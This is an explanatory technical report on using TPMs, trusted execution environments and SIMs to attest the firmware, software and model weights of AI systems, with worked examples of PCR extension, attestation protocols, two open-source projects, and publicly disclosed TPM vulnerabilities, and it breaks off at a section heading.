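# Hardware-Based Cryptographic Checks on the Security of AI Systems: TPMs, Trusted Execution Environments and SIMs

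## The checks and the hardware that performs them

Hardware-based integrity checking is a way to find out which software a computer is running, and whether anyone has altered it, without relying on that software's own output. A small protected part of the machine keeps cryptographic keys and signs a record of what the machine has loaded. A remote party reads the signed record and decides whether to trust the machine. Three kinds of hardware can hold the keys and sign the record: the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor found in most modern computers; the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area inside a main processor; and the secure element, the type of chip in a SIM or bank card. The term *isolated element* covers all three.

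Engineers developed these techniques for PCs, phones and payment cards. There is more to check in an AI system, because its behaviour depends on large data files and settings as well as on programs. Its *security state* consists of which firmware, software, model files and settings it is running, and whether they are approved.

### Two systems and what an attacker can change in them

A company rents a server in a provider's data centre and runs a language model on it. The model has about 50 billion weights, the numbers that training produced, which take up 100 GB at two bytes each. The company never sees the machine, and the provider's staff, or anyone who breaks into the provider's management systems, can reach layers of software beneath the company's own.

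A city mounts a camera on a roadside pole. A small vision model in the camera, perhaps 20 MB, counts vehicles, and the camera sends the counts over a mobile connection to a traffic control centre. The camera has modest computing power, nobody guards it, and anyone with a ladder can open the housing.

| Component | What a changed copy could do on the server | What a changed copy could do in the camera |
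|---|---|---|
| Firmware (the first code to run at power-on) | Load a modified operating system | The same, after someone rewrites the flash chip by hand |
| Operating system | Read customers' prompts from memory | Feed the model yesterday's video |
| Drivers | Alter data on its way to the GPU | Replace frames from the image sensor |
| Accelerator firmware | Copy weights out of GPU memory | Alter the results of the neural processor |
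| Inference software (the program that runs the model) | Log prompts or rewrite answers | Send invented counts without running the model |
| Weights | Substitute a cheaper or sabotaged model | Overlook any vehicle with a certain sticker |
| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbers) | Garble or change the meaning of chosen words | No tokenizer; the code that crops and scales frames is the counterpart |
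| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Add instructions that the customer never wrote | No prompt; the file of detection zones and thresholds is the counterpart |
| Safety filter | Let forbidden output through | Skip the blurring of faces and number plates |

Published designs cover different rows of this table. For small devices, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) covers the firmware, operating system, inference engine and model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties each output to the exact weights and a fixed system prompt. To interpret a claim that hardware has "verified" an AI system, one needs to know which rows the claim covers.

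### Why the main software cannot do the checking

The obvious way for the customer to check whether the rented server has the right weights is to log in, run a program that computes a fingerprint of the weights file, and compare that fingerprint with the one the model's developer published.

An attacker who controls the operating system can get round this in several ways. They can replace the fingerprinting program with one that prints the expected answer. They can also leave that program alone and change how the operating system reads files, so that the program receives the original weights while the inference software receives altered ones. Or they can wait until the check has finished and swap the file before the model loads, exploiting what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes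 to close this gap by checking the weights on the same GPU platform that runs them.

Signing the answer does not help if the signing key is stored in a file on the same machine, since the attacker can copy the key and sign anything. A second program that checks the first does not help either, because the attacker controls it too.

The solution is to put the record-keeping and the signing where the attacker's software cannot reach them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) is the standard reference on *remote attestation*, the procedure by which a machine proves its security state to a party elsewhere. It splits the machine into a target environment, which is the software under examination, and an attesting environment, which collects facts about the target and signs them. The attesting environment must be isolated enough that the target can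 neither tamper with it nor forge evidence about itself. The architecture allows isolation of varying strength. Ordinary separation between processes counts as minimal protection and fails against an attacker who already controls the operating system. A TEE counts as moderate protection. The strongest protection comes from specialised hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip or disturbs its power supply.

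### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is the camera's 20 MB model or the server's 100 GB one. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same digest. In this field, a *measurement* is a digest of a component, recorded for later comparison with an approved digest, the *reference value*. The comparison shows only whether the two digests match, so a harmless copy re-saved in a different file format fails it, as does a sabotaged set of weights.

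A *digital signature* shows whose key approved a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the signature came from the private key and belongs to that exact message. *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes signed hashes as the standard way to protect data integrity and warns that compromised hardware would undermine both the hashes and the signatures. Most TPMs in use sign with RSA or elliptic-curve keys, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM standard, released version 185, which includes two algorithms meant to withstand such a computer. ML-DSA can be used for the keys that sign reports, and ML-KEM for the key that identifies the chip.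 The consortium expects the industry to take some time to migrate fully.

A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain holder, and a *certificate chain* is a series of certificates in which each signer's key has a certificate from the next signer up. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the chip's maker typically certifies one key inside the TPM, the endorsement key. A certificate authority then confirms that a second key is in the same chip and certifies it for signing reports. Whoever checks a report follows the certificates up to a key they already store and trust, usually the manufacturer's.

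A *nonce* is a random number that the checking party picks afresh for each request. If the isolated element includes the nonce in what it signs, an attacker can't save a signed report from Monday, when the camera was clean, alter the camera on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's report. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce proves the report was signed after the request, but the measurements inside it may be far older. In November, a camera that last restarted in March can still produce a newly signed report of what it loaded in March.

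The pieces fit together in one short message. For measurements $m$ and a nonce $n$, the isolated element sends $m$, $n$ and

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m \,\|\, n),$$

where $sk$ is a private key that never leaves the element and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the recipient's side as three checks: the signature is valid under the processor manufacturer's certificate chain, $m$ matches a reference that the recipient trusts, and $n$ is fresh.

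### Three kinds of isolated element

A TPM has its own memory and cryptographic functions, which the host computer can reach only through a fixed set of commands. The host can add measurements to some of the TPM's registers but cannot set them to a value it chooses, so these registers suit records that nobody should be able to rewrite. *Secure platforms (advanced)*, a Tampere University course page, ranks dedicated chips as the strongest TPMs, followed by modules inside a larger chip, and then TPMs implemented only in firmware or ordinary software. Software TPMs are mainly useful for development.

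A TEE isolates part of the main processor and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines. The processor encrypts data before storing it in memory, which protects the data even when an attacker has compromised the operating system, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Early designs shielded a single application. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes newer ones from Intel, AMD and Arm that shield a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. In 2022 ETSI knew of no AI accelerators with a TEE, but *Attestable Audit* (2026) names three NVIDIA generations that have one (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). A TEE does not protect against bugs in the code inside it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers the technology very difficult to use securely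 and insufficient on its own to secure an entire system.

A secure element is a cheap chip with a small microcontroller, cryptographic co-processors, protected storage and a random number generator. Manufacturers mass-produce it for bank cards, passports, phones and SIM cards. It communicates through a few pins or a short-range radio link, and its designers put much of their effort into making it resist physical attack. The roadside camera already contains one in the SIM it needs to use the mobile network.

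| | What isolates it | How much it can compute | Who issues its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | A separate chip, or a protected mode of the main processor, behind a fixed command set | Hashes, signatures and key handling on small inputs | The TPM's maker certifies its endorsement key; a certificate authority certifies the keys that sign reports |
| TEE | Processor hardware that blocks and encrypts access to a region of memory | Nearly anything the processor can, and large models when a GPU has its own TEE | The processor's maker, and the GPU's maker for the GPU |
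| Secure element | A separate tamper-resistant chip with a narrow connection | Signatures and small programs | The card's issuer; for a SIM, the mobile operator |

AI models need more computation and memory than a TPM or SIM can provide, so each can only keep a record about software that runs elsewhere on the machine. A TEE on the rented server can contain both the inference software and the model's weights. The camera's designer has a cheaper processor and will more often start from a TPM, the SIM, or the small TEE that many phone-class processors include.

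### What a root of trust does

Each of these schemes relies on a *root of trust*, a component that no lower-level component can check. The Trusted Computing Group describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A buyer gets a certificate instead of a test, stating, for example, who made the element and what level of security evaluation it passed.

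The phrase covers several jobs, and standards bodies have long divided them up differently. ETSI's *Hardware-Based Root of Trust Specification* (2026), numbered TS 104 875 and published in May 2026, collects them into thirteen functions. Some concern updates, recovery or communication. The ones that matter most for checking a machine's security state are these:

- Measurement: hash every replaceable component before it runs, with each component hashing the next.
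- Verification: compare a component with a trusted reference on the device itself, before running it, and refuse to continue if the comparison fails.
- Storage: keep measurements, private keys and other secrets where the main software cannot read or change them, and tie access to some secrets to the device's state.
- Reporting: sign the measurements together with the device's identity and a nonce or similar proof of freshness, using a key that nobody can export.

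The name "verification" invites confusion with the remote verifier, a different thing altogether. ETSI's verification function works inside the device and needs no network.

ETSI notes that TPM specifications typically cover only measurement, storage and reporting. Even most of the measuring happens outside the chip. Other code sends digests to the TPM, which records whatever it receives without inspecting the machine's disk or memory. An altered operating system can therefore send the digest of a clean weights file. But the boot loader hashed the operating system before starting it, so the TPM already holds a digest that reveals the alteration, and the operating system has no command for erasing it. Earlier code hashed the boot loader in the same way, and so on back to the first code the processor runs after power-on, which nothing has hashed. That code is the root of trust for measurement,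 and if someone can change it, the whole record is worthless.

A TPM reports on whichever machine sends it measurements, so a genuine TPM attached to the wrong machine would still sign a report that looks genuine. The Trusted Computing Group therefore provides for a second certificate, in which an outside party, typically the computer's maker, vouches that the machine contains a genuine TPM and a trusted path to it from the code that takes the measurements.

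*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A customer who rents a server has less need to trust the provider's administrators, but now depends on the chip maker's statements, supply chain and handling of keys.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The verification and measurement functions lead to two different ways of starting a machine.

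In *secure boot*, the root of trust for verification checks the first replaceable component against a known-good reference in protected memory, and runs the component only if it passes. Each component then checks the next in the same way. If a check fails, under ETSI's procedure the device stays in a secure state, recovers a known-good copy, or starts the sequence again.

Under *measured boot*, each component hashes the next one, stores the digest, and then runs that component whatever the digest is. After startup, the reporting function signs the set of digests. A remote party compares them with its list of approved values and can see which component differs. The Trusted Computing Group states that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, provided that it reports the state accurately.

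Suppose somebody tampers with the camera's operating system. With secure boot, the camera does not run the altered system, and the counts stop until the camera restores a backup or a technician arrives. With measured boot alone, the camera starts normally and sends false counts, and the control centre finds out only when it next requests a report and reads it.

The main weakness of secure boot on a rented server is that the provider usually controls the list of acceptable components. The customer cannot see that list or tell whether secure boot is on, whereas measured boot gives the customer evidence to judge. Signature-based secure boot also accepts old, properly signed components with known security holes unless someone maintains the device's list of revoked keys and versions. A machine can use both methods, and there is little reason not to, because secure boot refuses components the device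 recognises as bad and the signed measurements let an outsider confirm what it accepted.

Either chain may well stop at the operating system and leave out the model's weights. To report on a model version, a system must also hash the model file into the same record, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that not all deployments do so. The TPM's history gives some reason for caution. Its designers hoped to evaluate a PC's complete software stack, but *Secure platforms (advanced)* reports that the number of valid configurations grew too fast, and TPMs now mostly protect encryption keys, block firmware rollback and support the boot process. The designers' goal looks more realistic for AI systems like the two examples, because a camera with one job, or a virtual machine that runs only an inference server, has far fewer legitimate configurations than an office PC.

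*Attestable Audit* describes how the chain can be extended to the weights on a machine much like the rented server. The hardware measures the confidential VM as it launches, and a further log covers the inference server, whose source code is public. The server then hashes the proprietary weights and puts the digest in the signed evidence. A remote party can trust the digest because it has already checked the code that computed it. For devices like the camera, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* suggests tying the model's hash to the TPM's registers, so that the inference engine runs only if the hardware state and the model both meet set conditions.

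### Who judges the report

The field now uses the names that Birkholz and colleagues set out in RFC 9334, published in January 2023 by the IETF, the standards body for internet protocols. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result. The *relying party* reads the result and acts on it. An *endorser*, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the attester's ability to measure and sign, and a *reference value provider* tells the verifier which digests are approved.

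For the rented server, the attester is the confidential VM together with its GPU. The relying party might be a customer about to send medical records to the model, or the model's developer, who stores the 100 GB of weights on the server in encrypted form and hands over the decryption key only after a good attestation result. RFC 9334 describes a use case similar to the developer's, in which a manufacturer protects a machine-learning model inside devices that its customers own. The reference values would come from the processor's maker for the firmware, the open-source project for the inference server, and the developer for the weights, and somebody has to collect them and keep them current.

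For the camera, the traffic control centre is the relying party because it adjusts signals according to the counts. RFC 9334 also gives traffic control as an example of equipment that should accept commands only from devices whose state satisfies a policy. The city can run the verifier and the control centre on one machine, because a single organisation may hold several roles.

If the cloud provider runs the verifier for its own servers, the customer still has to take the provider's word. The customer can avoid this by running the verifier in-house. Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier must itself go through attestation before anyone accepts its results, but the customer then has to appraise at least that one machine.

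## Recording and signing a machine's software state with a TPM

When the rented server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one and sends the digest to the TPM, which keeps it in a *platform configuration register*, or PCR. A TPM has 24 of these, each wide enough for a single digest, so a register cannot hold a list. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain, software can only *extend* it. The TPM joins the register's old contents to the new measurement $m$, hashes the result and stores that hash:

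$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\mathrm{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

### One boot, four measurements

Suppose that all the server's measurements go to one register, which holds 32 zero bytes at power-on. The first code to run measures the rest of the firmware ($m_1$), the firmware measures the boot loader ($m_2$), and the boot loader measures the operating system ($m_3$). The inference software then sends $m_4$, a 32-byte digest that stands for the 100 GB of weights. At the end the register holds

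$$P_4 = H(H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3) \,\|\, m_4).$$

The behaviour is easier to see with small numbers and a toy rule in place of SHA-256. The rule multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Component | Its digest | Number to square | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (power-on) | | | 0 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 47 |
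| Boot loader | 35 | 505 | 12 |
| Operating system | 58 | 178 | 62 |
| Weights | 70 | 690 | 24 |

Swapping the order of the boot loader and the operating system changes the result from 24 to 72, even though the four digests are the same. Osborn and Challener (2013) therefore treat a PCR value as representing one unique sequence of extensions.

Now suppose an attacker has altered the operating system, so that its digest is 59. The register goes to 31, and after the weights to 64. By that point the attacker controls the machine and can send the TPM any digest they like, so they look for one that brings the register back to 24. Under the toy rule they can find it: 89 in place of 70 does the job. With SHA-256 they would need a 32-byte input that hashes, together with the current register value, to one particular output. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, at around $2^{256}$ attempts.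 The TPM has no command for taking a measurement back out, and restarting the machine clears the register but also starts the chain again from the firmware. (Running software can reset a couple of registers set aside for debugging and applications, so the weights should not go there.)

Real machines spread their measurements over several registers. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation for a widely used open-source firmware, lists PCR 0 for firmware code, PCR 4 for the boot manager and PCR 7 for the secure boot policy. Among the first eight registers, even-numbered ones generally hold measurements of code and odd-numbered ones measurements of configuration, according to ZEDEDA's *TPM PCR Index Security Implications*. PCRs 8 to 15 are for the operating system. The Linux boot loader GRUB measures its command strings into PCR 8 and the files it opens into PCR 9, as TianoCore's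 *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes. An AI server also has to measure its weights into one of these registers, and UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* warns that reusing a register that another component already extends is likely to cause problems later.

### Replaying the event log

A final PCR value doesn't show which measurements produced it. If a verifier expects 24 and sees 64, it can't tell whether a routine kernel update or a rootkit caused the difference. The machine therefore also keeps an *event log*, an ordinary list of every measurement with its register and a short description. The verifier starts from zero, repeats each extension in the log, and compares the result with the register value that the TPM signed. It then checks each entry against its reference values.

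The log needs no protection of its own because the verifier can check it against the signed register. With the altered operating system, an accurate log contains 12, 35, 59, 70. Replaying it gives 64, which matches the register, and the verifier sees that 59 is not an approved operating system. If the attacker changes the 59 to 58, the replay gives 24, which does not match the 64 in the signed register.

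Replaying requires the whole log, which can be spread across several files. Lacko and Švenda placed a recorder between virtual machines and an emulated TPM and captured 1,000 boots for each version of systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, from 245 to 258. The main event log matched the captured measurements, but some measurements were in other files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system uses them, extends PCR 10 and keeps its own list, and several systemd tools log their extensions of PCRs 11 and 15 separately. A verifier that requests only the main log cannot replay those registers. They also found that systemd's boot loader had been measuring the kernel's command line since 2016, five years before the documentation mentioned it.

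None of this reveals a component that was never measured, because such a component leaves no log entry and causes no mismatch. Lacko and Švenda say their method cannot detect one either. Changes made after loading also go undetected. If an attacker exploits a bug in the inference server and overwrites some of the weights in GPU memory, no software sends the TPM a new digest, and the registers keep their startup values.

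### What a quote contains

A *quote* is the TPM's signed statement of its PCRs. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of registers, and the TPM fills in a fixed structure and signs it. *TPM2 Quote* lists the fields:

| Field | Contents | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | A constant that marks structures the TPM generated | Rejects anything without it |
| Type | A code for "quote" | Rules out other kinds of signed statement |
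| Signer | The name of the signing key | Checks that it is the expected key |
| Extra data | Whatever the caller supplied, normally the nonce | Compares it with the nonce it sent |
| Clock information | Running time, counts of resets and restarts, and a flag for whether the clock is reliable | Notices if the machine rebooted between two quotes |
| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Looks for known flaws |
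| PCR selection | Which registers the quote covers | Checks that it includes the ones it asked for |
| PCR digest | One hash over the values of those registers | Compares it with a hash of the replayed values |

A verifier can easily overlook which PCRs a quote covers. If the server recorded the weights in PCR 14, a quote over PCRs 0 to 7 has a valid signature but doesn't cover the weights. The PCR digest is a single hash, so the server also has to send the register values or the log.

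*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* includes a small test of this procedure for an AI system. The test used a software TPM on one workstation and put a placeholder for the model's digest into PCR 3. When that register held a different digest, the signature was still valid but the comparison with the reference failed, so a verifier that checked only the signature would have accepted a swapped model. The test did not hash a real model, so it confirms little beyond the logic of the procedure. It also combined a hash of the AI agent's output with the nonce in the extra-data field, so that one signature covers both the output and the machine's registers.

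A fresh nonce does not stop a compromised server from forwarding the request to a clean machine and returning that machine's answer.

### Tying the signing key to a genuine TPM

Anyone can sign the approved PCR values with a key they have just generated, so the verifier needs to know that the signing key is held in a real TPM.

*Peacock* (2026) notes that a device has to create a separate *attestation key* to sign quotes, because the TPM does not permit the simplest approach, signing them with the endorsement key that the TPM's maker has certified. Most endorsement keys can only decrypt, according to *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*, though some TPMs, including Google Cloud's virtual ones, have an additional endorsement key that signs. Separate keys also help privacy, because recipients could track a machine that signed every quote with the same permanent key.

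The verifier therefore has to get from a decryption key it trusts to a signing key it has never seen. The procedure, *credential activation*, goes like this:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. The server sends the verifier the public half, along with the endorsement key's certificate.
2. The verifier follows the certificate back to the manufacturer. It also computes the attestation key's *name*, a hash of the public key and its properties, such as whether the private half can ever leave the TPM.
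3. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it to the endorsement key, with the attestation key's name bound into the ciphertext.
4. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it currently holds a key with exactly that name.
5. The server returns the secret. The verifier, or a certificate authority acting for it, can now certify the attestation key.

According to Debian's documentation, the procedure also shows that the new key has acceptable properties. An attestation key works only in attestation commands, so an attacker cannot get it to sign a fabricated quote. Arch Linux's *tpm2_makecredential(1)* describes the result as a guarantee that both keys are in the same TPM. In August 2026 that guarantee turned out to have a flaw, described below.

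### Sealing a key to a software state

Someone elsewhere must read a quote, but *sealing* uses the same registers to protect a secret on the machine itself, without using a network.

Suppose a model's developer delivers the weights encrypted. During setup, the TPM encrypts the short decryption key together with a policy that allows its release only if PCRs 0, 4 and 9 hash to a stated value. At each start, the inference software requests the key and the TPM hashes the current contents of those registers. If somebody has altered the operating system, the hash doesn't match the stated value and the weights stay encrypted. The policy can also cover a register that holds the digest of the encrypted weights file.

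Once the TPM has released the key, it sits in the server's ordinary memory, outside the TPM's control. The inference software can at least extend one of the registers with an arbitrary value right after it reads the key. The registers then no longer match the key's policy, so a program that breaks in later cannot get the key from the TPM until the next restart.

Something close to this exists for small devices. In October 2026 the Trusted Computing Group described a firmware TPM from its member SecEdge that keeps an AI application encrypted in flash memory and locked to one device. When the model runs, a program in a secure enclave checks the application, decrypts it and loads it into memory. The account is promotional and gives no test results.

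Updating a machine can lock its sealed keys even when nothing is wrong. A patched kernel has a new digest, so the registers no longer match the values the key was sealed to. Firmware updates cause the same problem through PCR 0 or 1, and boot loader updates through PCR 4. ZEDEDA's edge-computing system, EVE-OS, relies on PCR 0 for the seal on its storage vault, so a firmware update can lock that storage too. An operator can predict the new values and reseal the key before each update, but has to do this correctly on every machine and needs a recovery key in case it fails.

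A signed policy avoids this. The seal specifies the developer's public key instead of fixed PCR values, and the TPM accepts any set of values with a valid signature from that key. The developer signs the expected values for each release and ships the signature with the update. Old signatures remain valid, however, so an attacker can reinstall an old kernel with known vulnerabilities and the TPM will still release the weights. To prevent that, the policy must also check a version counter inside the TPM that each release increments.

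Sealing a model's key to PCR values can also do harm if a failed check shuts the model off. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 slide deck from the certificate company DigiCert, Trzupek describes an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. The plan is to record the scanner's PCR values once in a known-good state, encrypt the weights, and release their key only after attestation succeeds. Because a model that shuts off mid-scan could endanger the patient, Trzupek would enforce the check only at startup and key release, and would define a safe fallback mode. Trzupek also says that no standard format yet exists for publishing reference values for weights, although one exists for firmware.

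### BlindLlama and AICert

Around 2023, the startup Mithril Security built two open-source systems that applied these mechanisms to AI models. BlindLlama was a service for running open language models on a cloud server, designed to keep the server's operators from reading users' prompts. According to Mithril Security's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the server recorded the usual boot measurements, then measurements of the inference server's code, the model weights and the TLS certificate that protects the connection. The certificate's hash went into PCR 15, as Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* specifies.

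Before sending a prompt, the client software checked the certificate chain for the attestation key, then the signature on the quote, then the hashes. It compared registers that should never change, such as those for firmware, with fixed values, and recomputed the application's registers from the event log. Including the TLS certificate was a good design choice, because a client could otherwise verify a clean server and then send its prompt to a different one.

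BlindLlama was claimed to keep data confidential even from Mithril's own administrators. But according to the same documentation, Microsoft's Azure had not signed an endorsement for the TPM's attestation key. Without that endorsement, the client's first check could not show that the key belonged to a real Azure TPM, and the other two showed only that somebody had signed the right hashes. The design also relied on Mithril's review of its own server code, because a matching hash does not reveal whether the code leaks data.

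AICert recorded how a model was trained. It measured a fixed, publicly auditable software image as the machine started, hashed the base model and other inputs into PCR 14, ran the training job, and hashed the trained model into PCR 8. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says that AICert's certificates contain "irrefutable proof of model provenance". On its project page, Mithril Security went further and said that builders could prove they had not trained a model on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data.

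A digest of the training data identifies a file, but someone still has to open the file to see whether it contains copyrighted text. AICert's tool compared most of the TPM's registers (PCRs) with known values but left PCRs 8, 14 and 15 for users to check by hand, including the registers that record the inputs and the finished model. Some of the input hashes were SHA-1, for which researchers have long been able to produce two different files with the same digest. The figure for computing power came from the training software's own report. AICert's choice of registers could also cause conflicts, since Lacko and Švenda found that the boot loader on a standard Fedora 43 system already extends PCR 8 and another startup component extends PCR 14.

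In *AICert v1.0*, Millet announced a full release supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, but the project page carried a warning not to use AICert in production. By the spring of 2025 both projects looked dormant. The code for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) had last changed in June 2024, and the code for its *blind_llama_client* (2023) in July 2024. Meanwhile, the company had used a grant from OpenAI to work on *blindllama-v2* (2023), which runs inference inside an enclave. A TPM can be used to verify the server's code, but it doesn't hide prompts in the server's memory from whoever runs the underlying machine, which is probably why the successor uses different hardware.

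### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

Both of Mithril's projects used cloud TPMs, which are software rather than physical chips. All TPMs accept the same commands, but the software and people a verifier must trust depend on where the TPM runs.

| Type | Where it runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A chip of its own on the motherboard | Its own protected storage | Someone who opens the case can tap or interfere with the wires to the processor |
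| Firmware | Protected code inside the main processor | No exposed wires | Often keeps its state in a separate flash chip on the motherboard |
| Virtual | Software run by the cloud provider | Easy to give one to every virtual machine | The provider's hypervisor controls its isolation |

An integrated TPM, such as Microsoft's Pluton, is a security processor built into the main chip. An attacker would have to take the chip's casing apart to reach its connections. Some designs put TPM functions on a SIM.

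TPMs are usually ranked by how well the chip itself resists tampering, with discrete chips at the top. This ranking can be misleading for a stolen laptop or the roadside camera, because the wires to a discrete chip are easier to attack than the chip. For the rented server, it matters more who runs the TPM. Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer virtual TPMs, which give customers a useful record of the boot if they are worried about outside hackers but help very little against the provider's own staff, who may control the hypervisor that isolates the TPM. Confidential VMs are designed to solve this by keeping the TPM's software out of the hypervisor's reach.

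### Attacks through the TPM's own commands

Many manufacturers build their products from the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes with the TPM standard, so a single bug can affect several products. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026) lists corrections to one version of the code from 2019 onwards. A June 2025 entry covers a signing function that did not check which type of signature it had received. Vulners' *Cert CC* records the flaw as CVE-2025-2884, an out-of-bounds read, which means the TPM could read memory outside the intended data.

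Two more serious flaws became public in August 2026, both found by Intel researchers. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) describes one that breaks step 4 of credential activation. The attacker makes an attestation key in ordinary software and loads only its public half into the TPM. They then delete the public half from the TPM and start a hash computation, which takes over the same slot in the TPM's memory. The TPM does not erase the old key's name from the slot. When the verifier's encrypted secret arrives, the attacker points the TPM at that slot, the name matches, and the TPM decrypts the secret. The certificate authority then certifies a key whose private half the attacker holds, so the attacker can sign any PCR values.

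The other flaw has the same result but relies on timing. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the code takes slightly different times to reject different malformed ciphertexts. An attacker can send many variations, time the replies, and work out the verifier's secret without the TPM releasing it.

Both attacks require elevated privileges on the machine. This is little reassurance, because remote attestation is supposed to catch an attacker who already controls the operating system, and such an attacker has those privileges.

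Manufacturers fix both flaws with new TPM firmware, but the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) notes that TPM updates are rare, need cooperation from both the TPM's maker and the computer's maker, and are hard to roll out at scale. Some TPMs may also allow a return to old firmware, so the guidance advises checking repeatedly instead of trusting a TPM permanently after one update. Newer TPMs can offer keys that change with the firmware version.

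In the meantime, verifiers can defeat the slot-reuse attack with a different enrolment procedure that reveals when a key is held outside the TPM. They can counter the timing attack by switching to elliptic-curve endorsement keys or setting a time limit. The attack needs about one decryption per bit of the padded secret, so if the fastest affected TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a limit of 100 seconds lets the attacker recover fewer than half the bits.

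The day after disclosure, CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) listed AMD and Intel as affected. It listed the status of 31 of its 37 organisations as unknown, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several makers of discrete TPMs. The open-source library libtpms, which emulates TPMs in software, had already fixed the slot bug and was not vulnerable to the timing attack in normal builds. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, AMD sent the first fixes to computer makers in May 2026 and was still issuing others in August. Owners then had to wait for their manufacturer's update.

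In 2019 the TPM-FAIL attack recovered private signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip by measuring how long signing took. Both companies issued fixes. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge quotes just as well as one with a falsely certified key.

### Attacks with a screwdriver

Once an attacker opens the case, the easiest target is the connection between a discrete TPM and the processor. When the TPM unseals a key, it may send the key over that connection unencrypted. ITPro's *It’s not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole* reported in 2026 that an attacker can exploit this in less than a minute with a cheap tool bought online. HP responded with TPM Guard, a firmware update planned for July 2026 that it hoped to make an industry standard. Earlier defences relied on switches that detect the removal of the back cover, but HP's Ian Pratt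 described a training session that taught people to drill a hole and glue the switch down.

An attacker with access to the same wires can also fake the record of what the machine booted. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that force a discrete TPM to reset while the computer keeps running. The reset returns the registers to zero, and the attacker then sends the digests of a clean boot in the right order. The TPM will sign a record of that clean boot even though the machine is running different software. No hash function prevents this, because the attacker restarts the chain instead of trying to reverse it.

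Firmware TPMs have no such wires, but they share the processor's power supply. In 2023 the faulTPM attack used brief voltage disturbances to extract secrets from AMD's firmware TPM, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*. Once an attacker has the TPM's secrets, a sealed key is protected only by the passphrase the owner added, if any.

Members of the same group at Technische Universität Berlin presented another attack in November 2026. A firmware TPM has no storage of its own, so it encrypts its state, including the count of wrong PIN guesses, and writes it to the motherboard's flash chip. The researchers made the TPM accept an outdated count. On some Winbond flash chips, a voltage glitch reveals, in about a second, the key that protects the chip's anti-rollback counter. On AMD machines, a device between the processor and the flash chip can block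 the command to increase the counter unnoticed, because the processor never checks that the increase happened. On two AMD desktops whose flash had no such counter, writing back an old copy of the state was enough.

Vulnerabilities involving AMD and Winbond cut the worst-case time to guess a six-digit startup PIN for BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, from about 19 years to 20 days. unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026) reports that AMD scheduled its fixes for between November 2026 and February 2027, while Intel replied that the research had not shown a flaw in any Intel component. Winbond had given no date for a fix, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* says owners of affected machines would have to replace the chip. The researchers recommend adding at least two digits to the PIN, which raises the worst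 case to about six years.

A longer PIN can't protect the city's camera, because the camera has to restart after a power cut with nobody there to type one. If its TPM holds a sealed key for the vision model, the TPM will release the key to any startup that produces the right measurements. Someone who steals the camera can therefore start it normally and read the key off the wires between the TPM and the processor or, if the TPM is in firmware, attack the processor's power supply.

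## Verifying model weights that are too large for the chip

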